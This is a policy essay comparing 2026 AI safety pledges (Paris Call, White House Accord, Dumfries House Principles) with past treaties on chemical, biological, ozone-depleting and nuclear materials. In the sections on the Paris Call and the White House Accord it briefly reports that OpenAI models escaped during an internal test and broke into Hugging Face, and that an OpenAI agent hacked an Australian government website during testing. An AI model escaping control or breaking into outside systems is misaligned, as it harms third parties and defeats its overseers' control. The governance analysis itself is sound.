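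The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies, and four civil society supporters, including the researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. It says the declaration is open to new endorsements. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omitted one company, Sakana AI, without explanation and kept the other nine: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

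Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, but this was true, at most, of what participants said in the discussion, not of what was signed.

In Paris in February 2025, 61 countries including China endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The statement covered broad aims, such as wider access to AI, that a government could endorse while giving up very little. By November 2026 Britain, but not China, had joined the narrower declaration on safety.

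This is a serious gap for common security between Washington and Beijing. Two leading American developers have made promises that their government has not, and no major Chinese developer has made them.

### What the developers promised

In the Paris Call, developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. Under this wording, a developer that already decides which outsiders may test its models could keep doing so.

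The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop any model operations they control, including "during training and internal use". This covers the kind of internal test in which OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies signed. A model that attacks someone else while running on its developer's servers is still within the developer's control, but a copy of its weights on another machine is not. The text doesn't specify what level of danger would require a developer to shut a model down.

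The declaration's section on incident reporting commits signatories to less than its heading suggests. They say they are committed to information sharing and early warning, but only recognise the value of improving existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The section sets no deadline for reports and does not specify who must receive them. If OpenAI's July break-in happened again, the company could take five days to identify itself, as it did then, without violating the declaration.

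Another clause commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. Its effect therefore depends on national law. The clause adds little where companies already have a duty to meet demanding standards, and it requires nothing in countries that have no standards.

Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need for clearer liability for large-scale damage that crosses borders. All parties agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which could help a rival government that has no access to the models.

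According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth. The text supports this criticism because it has no common limit on risk, no body to judge a breach and no penalty. The French and Dutch versions list "verification", a word missing from the Canadian version, among the areas that need quick results, but they don't say how anyone would verify compliance. CeSIA had worked on common limits before the declaration, helping to organise a workshop on international red lines for AI alongside the India AI Impact Summit, according to its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*.

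A defender could answer that governments often begin with a declaration and add duties later, and that a public promise gives employees, journalists and legislators something to quote. This is a fair defence of the shutdown clause, but it works less well for clauses so qualified that nobody could show a company had broken them.

### The White House Accord

The American government had already chosen a different kind of agreement with its own companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI business of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a self-regulatory framework.

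The accord consists of controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary but notes that it leaves room for later federal law. The companies signed under pressure. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that a week before the signing, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing.

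The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

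These promises are more specific than most of the Paris promises, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The auditor's job is less clear. Each company chooses its own auditor and must hire it at least a month before the internal standards are due, but the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audit. An audit could therefore show that a company follows its own rules without showing that the rules are adequate.

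Accounts differ on whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Stan also calls the pledges voluntary. "Nonbinding" is the better description unless the government names a penalty.

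American law may provide a weak penalty anyway. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might treat broken safety promises the same way. A violation would be easier to prove if a company had no auditor than if it had an inadequate one. Enforcement would also depend on an agency of the same government that negotiated the accord.

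In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. LaCasse reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wants to go further and in December asked Congress for a standalone AI regulator, which would turn signatories into regulated parties.

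The accord is limited as an instrument of common security because the companies made their promises to the US government, so China has no right to see the audits or to complain if nobody carries them out. The accord could still help prepare for a treaty, since the US government would need auditors and internal safety teams to keep any promise it later made to China.

### The Dumfries House Principles

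A third text, containing ten principles, appeared in early December 2026. It followed two months of negotiation that began after King Charles III invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles. LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

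Some of the principles are that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. Others concern the environment, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether any of them bind the companies, and a charity has no power to enforce them.

| Company | Paris Call | White House Accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
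| Google | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Not among those LaCasse lists |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | Not among those LaCasse lists |

Google does not seem to object to safety pledges in general. It accepted outside auditors in Washington and general principles in Scotland, but did not join the text with foreign governments. It may have disliked a particular clause or preferred to deal with one government, and its absence from the list does not show which.

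### OpenAI's proposal for a body with China in it

None of these agreements includes China, the rival that American officials worry about most. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, said in May 2026 that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He spoke hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

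As a modest first step, Lehane proposed linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, with the AI safety institutes that other countries were setting up. Governments could then compare test results without a treaty. The Paris Call later endorsed cooperation through an existing network of such bodies, but the United States did not sign it.

OpenAI would gain from its own proposal. Lehane described the American lead in AI as the opportunity to create the body, and an American-led body would probably write rules that American developers could meet. Common rules would also raise costs for Chinese competitors, which OpenAI accused of using its models' answers to build cheaper products with fewer safeguards. If the body punished this practice, known as distillation, it would protect OpenAI's revenue as well as the public.

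OpenAI's self-interest does not make the idea bad. The company also wanted the US government to require testing of the most advanced models in a classified setting, while the administration was preparing an order that relied on voluntary review. Compulsory tests would burden OpenAI too, although a large company can handle them more easily than a small one.

The proposal's weakness is that Lehane wanted the United States to lead, whereas the IAEA has many members and no single state runs it. China would have reason to object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan. White House officials had also already said they would reject worldwide governance of AI. The dialogue the two governments set up in September gave companies no formal role.

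### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and eleven co-authors offered a way to reach companies without their signatures in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They call it jurisdictional certification. It has these parts:

1. States create an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each jurisdiction's laws and regulators meet the standards, and certifies those that do. It does not license individual developers or models.
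3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
4. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

Certification could depend on adopting the trade bans, so every new member would add to the pressure on non-members. Trager and his co-authors borrow from bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering. For example, the aviation body checks whether governments supervise their airlines properly, and airlines from countries with poor records can lose access to foreign airports.

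Under this arrangement, each developer answers to its national regulator, which can inspect and fine it. A government that lets its developers break the rules loses its certificate, and other governments then apply the penalty at their own borders. This requires neither a world police force nor a company's consent.

It also deals with developers that threaten to move abroad. The company in the earlier example earns a profit of 3 from advancing and faces an expected loss of 2. If it moved to an uncertified country and lost half its market, its profit would fall to 1.5 and its expected payoff to −0.5, so it would do better to stay and obey the rules.

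States are harder to deter than companies. In the game with a gain of 15, a state that advances alone expects a payoff of 11, so a limit that preserves 8 cannot hold by itself. Between states that trust each other, a trade ban makes the limit hold if a state that cheats would lose more than 3 in trade. A small exporter could easily lose that much. The United States and China have large home markets, so they would lose a smaller share, and the ban would not reduce the military lead that makes advancing alone attractive.

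The ban also hurts the states that impose it. The nine states on the Dutch government's list could in theory refuse American AI until the United States regulated its developers to an agreed standard. But their firms and public services would lose the best models available, so the threat is not very believable. If the United States and China both joined, the ban could work well against everyone else.

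Customs officers would also have trouble, because a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car, and anyone can download open weights without going through customs. Bans on chip exports are easier to enforce because chips are physical goods made in a few factories.

One precedent suggests that trade law would not necessarily block the scheme. The United States certified countries whose shrimp boats protected sea turtles and banned shrimp imports from many others. The World Trade Organization ruled against the policy in 1998 because the United States applied it unfairly, but accepted a revised version in 2001. The certifying states would find it harder to show that they were acting fairly if they were also protecting their own AI companies.

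O'Keefe's later *Chips for Peace* has similar elements but also offers members a share of AI's benefits, whereas Trager and his co-authors rely more on exclusion. Their scheme covers civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its army built dangerous AI. Common security would need a separate agreement on military AI.

### When companies write the rules

Companies that help write an agreement can shape it to suit themselves. The Paris Call contains the kind of qualifications one would expect if developers had a say in the drafting, but governments also like flexible language, and no public record shows who asked for which phrase. The White House Accord is a clearer case because each company writes the internal standards that its own auditor will see.

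Excluding companies from negotiations also carries risks, because officials who don't understand how developers train models may ban the wrong thing or leave a loophole that any engineer would have spotted. A reasonable compromise is to let companies advise and comment in public while governments decide the final text. Independent experts need to be included too, because otherwise officials have no way to check a company's claim that a safeguard is impossible. The four civil society groups that supported the Paris Call could have provided that check, but supporting a finished text gave them no vote on it.

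Small companies may need protection from large ones. A rule that every developer must hire auditors and run a monitoring team would cost OpenAI a tiny part of its budget but might occupy most of a new competitor's staff. This unequal burden may be acceptable if common security is the only goal, since a few large developers are easier to watch. It is still a reason to be suspicious when a market leader asks for expensive rules.

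### Why pledges lapse

At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* counts sixteen such developers and calls the promise a starting point for common thresholds. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety details. Google denied breaking them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

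Competition makes such disputes likely. The company in the earlier example expects 1 from advancing. If it holds back while its competitors advance, it loses customers worth 2, so it expects −2. A pledge to hold back will therefore change its behaviour only if it expects to lose more than 3 in reputation or penalties by breaking it. If outsiders notice only half of all breaches, the loss when caught must exceed 6.

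A pledge is much easier to keep when every competitor keeps it. No company loses customers by holding back, so breaking the pledge needs to cost only a little more than 1. This is the best argument for having companies sign together. It is also why Google's and Meta's absence from Paris matters, since a signatory that paused a dangerous model could lose business to them.

Signing an agreement together helps only if each company believes that the others will comply. Clothing brands in Bangladesh had inspectors in the factories and faced arbitration. The AI pledges of 2026 rely on auditors who have not started work and on incident reports that companies may interpret as they like. A law that covers all competitors would help more.

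### A seat beside governments

Some people will object to chief executives signing security agreements alongside prime ministers, because voters can remove a prime minister, while Altman and Amodei answer to boards and investors. If states treat developers as equals in security talks, the developers may come to expect a veto over later rules.

The International Labour Organization has included employers in treaty-making for a century. Each country sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and all of them vote on new labour conventions. But a convention legally binds a country only if its government ratifies it. Companies can therefore have a formal voice without the standing of states. An AI body could copy this, but it would have to decide who would take the unions' place opposite developers.

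A company that signs an agreement also remains subject to its own government. An American order like the one in June could stop a developer from letting foreign evaluators test a model, even if the developer had promised in Paris to allow it. Foreign governments that negotiate directly with American developers may gain useful information, but they cannot count on getting it if Washington objects.

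### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A company can slow down on its own, and its pledge to do so is easier to keep if competitors join it. But an agreement to slow down together may be illegal, and the companies could be sued.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers brought such a suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The Associated Press reported their claim that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace. The claim looks difficult to prove because courts usually require evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements are not enough by themselves. But a signed promise to stop training above some limit would provide the evidence this suit may lack.

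A good motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding among its members before the US Supreme Court, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

This helps explain what companies have been willing to sign. Hiring an auditor, building a shutdown switch and reporting an accident do not reduce any company's output, so companies can agree on them with little legal risk. A joint pause in training would do much more for common security but would carry far more legal risk.

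Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks between companies. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Both may be right, because competitors can exchange information about accidents without a waiver but would be unwise to negotiate a pause without one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because companies could use a safety exemption to fix prices or keep out new competitors.

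Governments can secure joint restraint in ways that carry less antitrust risk. Companies can legally lobby together for a law, even one that limits competition, and a company that obeys a federal limit on training is not conspiring with its competitors. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment for the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether the Act could cover a slowdown in AI, and it would be poorly suited to an agreement that included Chinese developers.

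## What treaties covering private industry have achieved

Governments have tried several times to restrict profitable private industries for the sake of shared safety, with very different results. They have opened thousands of commercial chemical plants to foreign inspectors and ended nearly all production of the chemicals that did the most damage to the ozone layer. But in half a century they have not agreed on any routine inspections for biological weapons.

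*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in five security agreements. It concludes that strong inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements, and that the biological one suffered without them. Two of the five cases reveal little about private industry, because the START treaties limited the American and Russian governments' own missiles and the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls without inspectors. The paper leaves out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the clearest case of governments ending the sale of a profitable product.

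### Inspectors in commercial chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. It took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, predicted that the treaty would change arms control fundamentally, because earlier treaties had hardly affected private manufacturers. A rare exception was the American-Soviet missile treaty of 1987, under which Soviet inspectors spent years checking what left a private company's plant in Utah.

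The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private companies because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in inks and dyes, and a single reaction turns it into mustard gas. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The convention sorts such chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. It also covers plants that make other organic chemicals, since their equipment might be able to produce weapons.

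The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to companies through national law. In Britain, companies and universities that work with certain toxic chemicals must report their work and allow inspections, and they need a licence for the most toxic ones. About 350 organisations a year supply this information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Governments pass the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends its own inspectors to check it.

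By August 2025 these inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Their visits in China reached 500 in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. So both the United States and China already routinely let an international body into private plants.

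The visits are thinly spread. The OPCW (2025) gives these figures for 2024, from which the average waits follow:

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (few or no peaceful uses) | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 (some legitimate uses) | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 (made in large commercial quantities) | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
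| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Inspectors therefore visit a typical plant in the two largest groups about once in a generation. In 2024 they found no serious uncertainty about compliance, although 11 visits raised issues that needed more attention and 108 led to requests for fuller declarations. Trade records were worse, with discrepancies in 567 of 807 large transfers of listed chemicals between members. Such errors are probably mostly innocent, but they would make it easier to hide a real diversion.

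### How managed access works

Chemical companies worried less about the paperwork than about spies. The inspectors come from many countries, including their competitors' home countries, and a production method can be worth more than the plant. The convention deals with this through managed access. During an inspection of a suspicious site, the owner may:

- put away sensitive papers and log off computers;
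- cover equipment and displays;
- let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all;
- limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals, or traces of them, are present.

Owners can't simply refuse to answer questions about what they keep hidden from inspectors. The inspected country's government must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever is hidden has nothing to do with weapons. For routine visits, a government and the OPCW can agree in advance on what inspectors will see at a particular plant. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that, with this kind of preparation, inspections might only slightly increase the espionage that companies already faced.

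The most useful idea for AI is to limit what an inspector's instruments can report. Chemical weapons inspectors can set theirs to report only matches with listed chemicals, so they learn whether a plant has made nerve agent without learning what else it makes. A comparable program in a data centre would report whether a training run had passed an agreed limit and reveal nothing else about the model. But the program would be harder to trust than a chemical instrument, which can be tested on a known sample and measures properties that don't change to avoid detection. An AI inspector would also have to make sure that the data centre's owner had not altered the program or the records it read.

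### Inspections that nobody has requested

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The other member can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. Wasil and colleagues count this power among those that were crucial to the treaty's effectiveness, although no government has used it.

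The power to demand a surprise inspection may deter cheating, but a government that used it and found nothing would lose credibility and might face a similar demand in return. The US Congress weakened the power further in 1998, when it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbade inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. An AI treaty that relied on surprise inspections might face both problems, since the United States and China are rivals and each would have secrets to protect.

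The best-known violator of the Chemical Weapons Convention was a government, Syria's. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but its armed forces kept using chemical weapons. OPCW staff identified 26 problems with its declaration, and 19 were still open at the end of 2024. Syria amended the declaration twenty times under their questioning, adding a production plant and four research sites it had left out. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. The inspectors were right to distrust the declaration, but they couldn't make the government tell the truth, and they gained better access only after the government fell.

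### Why the chemical industry agreed

In September 1989, chemical industry associations from several rich countries backed an early treaty on chemical weapons at a conference in Canberra, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reports that the main American association, whose members had over 90 per cent of the country's capacity to produce basic chemicals, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade. About 2,000 American companies expected the convention to affect them.

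The industry had not always held this view. In the 1960s it lobbied for more spending on chemical warfare. After the lawsuits over Agent Orange, a defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, companies wanted a better reputation. In 1990 a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas, and the government gave up trying to force it. As in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the supplier wanted more restraint than its customer did.

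The industry also had a financial reason to support the treaty. Members may not trade chemicals on the first two schedules with non-members, so American exporters would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out. In a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, the American association's president warned of losing "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". That was at most 2 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports, but supporting a ban on nerve gas cost it even less. The Office of Technology Assessment added that companies could hope for looser export controls. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the treaty unverifiable and a burden to business, and suggested that the industry supported it in order to sell dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran.

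The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, days before it took effect. The chemical industry had made a real concession by accepting foreign inspectors, but it hadn't given up a product that mattered to its profits. In 2023, members of the convention still traded about 570,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals with one another.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. Western governments learned the programme's size from defectors, the first of whom arrived in Britain in 1989.

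Members of the Biological Weapons Convention started negotiating a protocol on declarations and visits in 1995. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, and the talks collapsed. Wasil and colleagues mistakenly attribute the text to VEREX, an earlier panel of scientists that only studied whether verification was feasible.

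Mahley gave his reasons in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence research and confidential business information at risk. His main argument was that there were too many sites to inspect effectively. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants that inspectors can recognise, but almost any sizeable biological facility could make weapons. The United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of relevant sites. Inspectors would visit a nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

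Commercial secrecy was also a serious concern. *Biological Weapons Convention* (Woollett, 2016) quotes a 1999 congressional bill stating that the loss of a single bacterial strain during an inspection could cost a company billions of dollars. In 1998 the American drug industry's association warned that visits might expose secrets, damage reputations and raise the price of medicines, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. Mahley said that even knowing a plant's capacity or layout could help a competitor. The State Department's poor handling of a 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana had made companies warier.

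When reporters asked whether drug companies had decided the matter, Mahley said no, according to USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He was probably right that they had not decided it alone, since the Defense Department and the CIA had secret research of their own to protect. But industry influenced the decision indirectly, because its demands for managed access helped weaken the proposed inspections, and officials then doubted that the inspections would work.

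Others thought the conflict between secrecy and inspection was exaggerated. Industry scientists working with CSIS (2004), an American think tank, designed trial inspections to show that visitors could monitor a plant without learning its secrets. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision "a huge mistake". According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, most other governments also believed the protocol could protect trade secrets.

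The protocol might have failed even if the United States had accepted it, because other governments had objections that trade secrets can't explain. In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004), who had been deputy head of the American delegation, blames Russia for trying to define the ban in ways that would protect its own programme. China, Iran and others wanted to end Western export controls, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse inspections on grounds of national security. Ward was defending his own side, but the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* also judges that the hard-line developing countries were no keener on a protocol than the Americans.

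The convention still has no formal verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that a working group has until the 2027 review conference to propose improvements, and that in August 2026 the United States was questioning whether verification should be "legally binding". The report also notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. A ban without inspectors can evidently do some good, but it could not reassure a government that suspected its rival of running another Soviet-style programme.

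### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, expanded plastic foam and propelled sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rose into the upper atmosphere and destroyed ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science, and in 1980 they and their customers formed an alliance to oppose further regulation. Around the same time, new American rules began to look unlikely, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes.

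The industry's position changed in 1986. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made customers willing to pay for them, and the alliance accepted some international limits. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Six months later, soon after new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. By 1992 governments had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996.

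CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, or 2 per cent of its sales. Only five companies made them in the United States. A treaty would bind foreign competitors too, and DuPont could expect to sell substitutes at several times the price of CFCs. No substitute was ready for most uses in 1987, so the market had not yet moved away from CFCs. The treaty created the demand that made research into substitutes worth paying for.

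Governments also gave other countries reasons to join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped importing refrigerators and other goods that contained them. They also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import ban on AI-designed goods that Trager and his co-authors propose would face the same difficulty. Poorer countries got ten extra years to switch and a fund that paid the additional cost. China and India joined after other members agreed to create the fund, which has since approved more than $4 billion in spending.

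The protocol can also change quickly. Members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, without ratifying a new treaty. By contrast, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not amend its schedules until 2019, after someone had used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. An AI agreement would need a procedure closer to Montreal's, because a limit on computing power goes out of date within a few years.

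Restraint was unusually attractive in the case of the Montreal Protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. In the game from earlier sections, this corresponds to a gain from advancing of less than −6, at which a state holds back whatever its rival does. The protocol therefore shows that governments can close down a product line, but not that they can resist a strong temptation to cheat.

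Some companies did cheat. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although production should have stopped everywhere by 2010. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. Scientists could detect the cheating without entering a factory because the gas escaped into air that anyone could sample. A secret training run leaves no similar evidence, except perhaps its electricity use.

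### Nuclear safeguards

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check reactors and fuel plants, many of which belong to companies. Countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also promised help with civilian nuclear technology. The inspectors compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to detect the loss of roughly the amount of material a first bomb might need, quickly enough for other governments to respond. For plutonium, that amount is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium, it is enough to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

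The International Atomic Energy Agency had to inspect enrichment plants without exposing the centrifuge designs that companies keep secret. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects them. In the early 1980s the countries with this technology agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year. Inspectors can look for suspicious changes to the pipes and check the enrichment level without studying how a centrifuge works. These inspections are a better precedent for data centres than missile counts are, because they allow profitable machines to keep running while outsiders check what the machines produce.

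The agency's worst failures happened at places that governments had not declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on enriching uranium in buildings at Tuwaitha, near others that inspectors visited regularly. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret plants in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Libya revealed its own programme in 2003, and in 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that the agency did not know about. The inspectors did better in North Korea, where their samples in 1992 contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had made.

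The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and the one under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partial. Nuclear inspectors make it hard to divert material from a declared commercial plant, but a government determined to cheat can build a secret one. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and many countries have accepted it.

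Inspectors can also lose access in a crisis. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons. States that planned to enforce an AI agreement by sabotage might likewise lose the ability to inspect a rival's data centres.

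The rules are also unequal, because the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises choose which of their civilian plants to open, and the agency inspects only a few of those. An AI agreement on the same pattern would bind the countries that trail in AI but exempt the two leaders, which matter most.

### How AI compares

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
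|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value of the restricted activity | Almost none for weapons | Almost none for weapons | About 2% of DuPont's sales | None for bombs, some for fuel-making | Most of a developer's expected income |
| Substitutes | Other uses of the chemicals continue | Other uses of the organisms continue | Available within years, at a higher price | Imported or low-enriched fuel | Older or specialised models, for some tasks |
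| Producers | About 5,000 inspectable plants | Possibly tens of thousands of US sites | Five US companies, others abroad | Many reactors, few enrichment plants | Few at the frontier, many behind it |
| Ease of verification | Moderate | Very hard | Fairly easy from the air | Good at declared sites, poor at hidden ones | Moderate for large data centres, poor for copied models |
| Military value | Limited for nuclear-armed states | Uncertain | Small | Very high | High and probably rising |
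| Result | Wide inspections, some state cheating | A ban without inspectors | Production nearly ended | Slower spread, but existing arsenals remained | Talks and voluntary pledges |

The most promising feature of AI for a treaty seems to be its small number of producers. Fewer companies train frontier models than make ordinary organic chemicals, and their data centres are larger and easier to find than most chemical plants. But the number may not stay small. Suppose that 20 data centres could train a dangerous model today and that the number tripled every year as training required less computing power. After five years there would be 4,860, almost as many as the plants open to OPCW inspectors. A few years later the total would resemble Mahley's estimate for biology, and his objection to random visits would apply. Negotiators who want a system like the one for chemicals therefore have reason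 to start while there are still few sites.

The military value of AI is the biggest obstacle to an agreement. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and the United States could do without nerve gas because it had nuclear weapons. CFCs had only minor military uses. Of the four treaties' subjects, only nuclear material has military value comparable to what governments expect from AI, and the strongest states kept their nuclear weapons. None of the four treaties made the leading powers give up anything they considered both profitable and decisive in war.

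### Were these industries giving up very little?

All four agreements restricted a small or replaceable part of an industry, whereas a cap on frontier training would affect AI companies' most valuable products. DuPont would have lost 2 per cent of its sales even if its substitutes had earned nothing. If a treaty stopped a developer from selling general models that provided 80 per cent of its income, other products would have to replace 97.5 per cent of the lost income to keep the total loss to 2 per cent. Medical or coding tools are unlikely to earn that much for most developers.

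The comparison slightly understates the economic stakes in the CFC case, because the chemicals were worth more to everyone else than producers' sales suggest. The industry's lobby estimated that American equipment dependent on CFCs was worth about $135 billion. Governments were willing to disrupt the use of all of it, and owners of refrigerators and air conditioners adapted over time because other chemicals could do the same job. A hospital that wanted a more capable general-purpose AI model could not so easily use an older one instead.

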